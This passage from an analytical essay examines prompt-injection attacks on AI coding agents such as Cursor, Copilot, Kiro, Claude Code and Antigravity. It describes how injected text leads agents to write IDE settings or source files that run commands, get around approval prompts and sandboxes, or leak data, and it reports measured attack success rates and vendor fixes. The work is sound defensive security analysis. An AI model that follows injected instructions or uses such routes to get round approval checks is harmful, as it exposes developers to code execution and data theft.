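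The fourth, about Kiro, comes closer. AWS says that injected instructions could lead to code execution through "Kiro IDE or MCP settings files" without human approval. An attack through an IDE settings file fits Marzouk's second case study, but one through an MCP settings file is harder to place, as Stepankin's Copilot finding was. AWS doesn't mention JSON schemas or workspace files.

The bulletin therefore confirms that one more product let its agent write settings that could start a program. It supports Embrace The Red's finding at least as much as Marzouk's, and it provides no evidence about a wider class of vulnerability.

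The fix was also partial. Kiro 0.1.42, released on 1 August 2025, asks for confirmation when the user has chosen Supervised mode. AWS describes no such change for Autopilot mode, where the agent works with less oversight. (The bulletin also lists 0.1.42 as the affected version, apparently by mistake.)

### How often injection succeeds

The assumption that injection will eventually succeed was easy to defend in 2025. *Your AI, My Shell* tested it with a system called AIShellJack, whose 314 malicious instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers hid each instruction in a rules file and asked Cursor or Copilot to reorganize a real project according to those rules. A program then compared the commands the agent ran with the ones the attacker wanted. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program had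 identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy.

When Cursor chose the model, the attack success rate was at least 66.9% on each of the five projects. The rate varied by product as well as by model. On one project, Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 69.1% of tests in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot. The lowest rate in any setup was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The design of *Your AI, My Shell* affects how far these numbers carry over to ordinary use. It assumed that the developer had let the agent run every command without approval, and it ran each test only once. It also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran only part of the intended command, although 89.6% of the successes it checked were complete. On the other hand, it worded the attacks plainly and didn't reword them after a failure, though a real attacker would. In a smaller test with 20 instructions,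 one way of framing them got 19 past the agent and another got none past it.

In another experiment, closer to IDEsaster, the injected text told the agent to put malicious commands into a source file, where they would run when someone ran the program. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the resulting file contained the malicious pattern. Requiring approval for terminal commands offers little protection here, because developers run their own code all the time. The experiment used source code, not editor settings, but it shows that agents at the time would readily write a harmful file when injected text told them to.

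Newer models resist attacks much better, at least in some tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in coding and other tasks. About 271,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or roughly 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attackers had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation, but having to conceal the attack made their task harder, so these rates aren't directly comparable with AIShellJack's.

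Anthropic's figures for coding are lower still. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. But when the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for coding attacks that adapt to the model's responses, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported.

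Other 2026 results are less reassuring. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. That average includes some older and smaller models, but newer ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). *IterInject* (2026) used software that revised the injected text after each failure, which raised the success rate from near zero to between 33% and 90% on models from the GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps revising them.

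Marzouk's assumption is now too strong if it means that a particular attack on a leading coding model will probably work. It is more reasonable for an attacker who can choose among many victims and models. If 0.5% of attempts succeed and 10,000 developers' agents read the same poisoned documentation, the attacker would steer about fifty agents. Even if all 200 independent attempts in a test fail, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

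Better training makes the first step of the chain less likely, and making that step a hundred times less likely cuts the total risk a hundredfold. But training doesn't change the file write or what the editor does in response. In an unpatched product that approves the write automatically, an attacker who gets past the model once faces no further obstacle. The protection is also lost if the user switches to a weaker model.

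### Who should fix it

Most of the vendors in Marzouk's case studies changed their products, but Anthropic at first relied on a warning. Its *VS Code Extension (Beta)* warned that Claude Code, when allowed to edit automatically, might change configuration files that the IDE then executes, which could bypass Claude Code's approval prompts for commands. It recommended using Restricted Mode for untrusted workspaces, approving edits manually, and taking extra care to use Claude only with trusted prompts.

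There is a reasonable case for leaving this to users. Anthropic doesn't control how VS Code reacts to a settings file, and a user has to allow automatic edits before the agent can change one without asking. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says that Claude Code has only the permissions users grant it, and that users are responsible for reviewing what it proposes.

Only one of the three recommendations, manual approval, interrupts the chain while the user keeps working with the agent. The extension doesn't work in Restricted Mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code*, so the first recommendation amounts to not using it on untrusted projects. Trusted prompts don't help when the malicious text is on a web page that the agent reads later. Manual approval works only if the user knows that a changed path in a settings file can start a program, which many developers probably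 don't know.

Anthropic has since added a control on writes to certain protected paths. *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code never approves these writes automatically, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The protected folders include `.vscode` and `.idea`, so the control covers the settings files in Marzouk's second case study. However, the extension now starts in auto mode by default, where a second model rather than the user reviews most actions, and that model could also make mistakes.

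A related view is that users should open only projects they trust. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) described two flaws in Antigravity, Google's AI editor, and Google's response comes close to this view. Google accepted both flaws as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing injected text. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

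Google's reasoning has some merit. Building or testing a project already runs its code, so a developer who trusts a malicious project is in danger even without an AI agent. The researchers' employer, Pillar Security, objects that trusting an unfamiliar project is an everyday part of the job. Opening only trustworthy projects also doesn't protect the developer once the agent has read a hostile web page.

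AWS took a different position from Google in June 2026. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer's software that could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files. The user had to trust the workspace first, but AWS still assigned a CVE and fixed the flaw. So even for a project malicious from the start, vendors disagree about how much a user accepts by clicking "trust".

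The vendor's responsibility seems clearest when the product's default settings let the agent write the file without asking for confirmation. Users who switch off every confirmation accept more of the risk. Even so, Roo Code's makers patched a flaw that affected only users who had turned on automatic approval, presumably because they expected many people to turn it on.

### What each defence stops

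Marzouk recommends several defences, and they act on different parts of the chain.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | The agent reading private data or writing a dangerous file | Harmful uses of the access that remains | The agent can do fewer jobs |
| Human approval | The file write, if the prompt comes before the editor processes the change | Changes that look harmless, and approvals given out of habit | Frequent interruptions |
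| Sandboxing | Damage outside the area in which a program is confined | Programs outside that act on the agent's files | Setup work, and tools that stop working |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Private data leaving the machine | Local damage, and data sent through permitted sites | Blocked downloads, and a list to maintain |
| Review of IDE features | The editor's automatic reaction | Features that reviewers overlook or developers add later | Engineering time and some convenience |

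Narrow tools work best when the dangerous files are easy to name. An editing tool can block changes to the `.vscode` folder without much loss, but it can't block all JSON writes because so many ordinary tasks require them. The restriction also has to cover terminal commands, which VS Code's check on sensitive files doesn't.

Human approval gives the developer a chance to stop any of Marzouk's chains if they see the change in time and understand it. It becomes less reliable with use, because people who confirm dozens of harmless edits stop reading them. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly to reduce this "prompt fatigue". Microsoft warns that even VS Code's manual permissions don't prompt for every action, and that saved approvals can let later actions through.

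A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. Many products sandbox only the agent's commands, which does little against IDEsaster because the editor remains outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues found that agents in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity could stay within their sandboxes and still cause harm, usually by writing something that a trusted program outside would later use.

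Running the whole editor in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer, is more effective because it also confines any program the editor starts. The attacker could still reach the project and any passwords or keys kept inside, so the developer has to decide which of these the editor needs. That takes effort, and some tools will need extra configuration.

Limits on outgoing traffic have to cover the editor as well as the agent. In the schema leak, the editor sends the request, so a rule that makes the agent ask before using the network would never apply. A limit on the whole machine or container would stop the leak, unless the attacker could receive data through a permitted site, but it would not prevent a malicious program from deleting files. Developers constantly download code packages and documentation, so a strict list of permitted sites soon gets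 in their way.

Reviewing the IDE's features is the defence that addresses the cause. Marzouk's "Secure for AI" principle says that designers should consider how an AI component could misuse a product's features, including those that were safe before AI was added. For each automatic feature, they would ask what happens if a stranger controls the file that triggers it. They could then remove the feature, restrict it or require confirmation. Cursor, for example, turned off schema downloads, but users lost help they relied on.

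Cohen and colleagues suggest that the product record whether the user, the original project or the agent created a file. An editor could then start a program named in settings the developer wrote, but ask first if an agent wrote them. This would be more convenient than removing the feature, but it would be hard to do reliably because an agent can change files through terminal commands and other programs, and the record would have to stay with a file when it is copied or renamed.

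Marzouk predicted that more IDE features would prove exploitable. Pillar's July 2026 findings support this, since they include several more features that act on files an agent can write. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, so it has an interest in making the problem look widespread. But Cursor fixed the flaws reported in its editor, and Google accepted the Antigravity reports as valid, though it disputed their severity.
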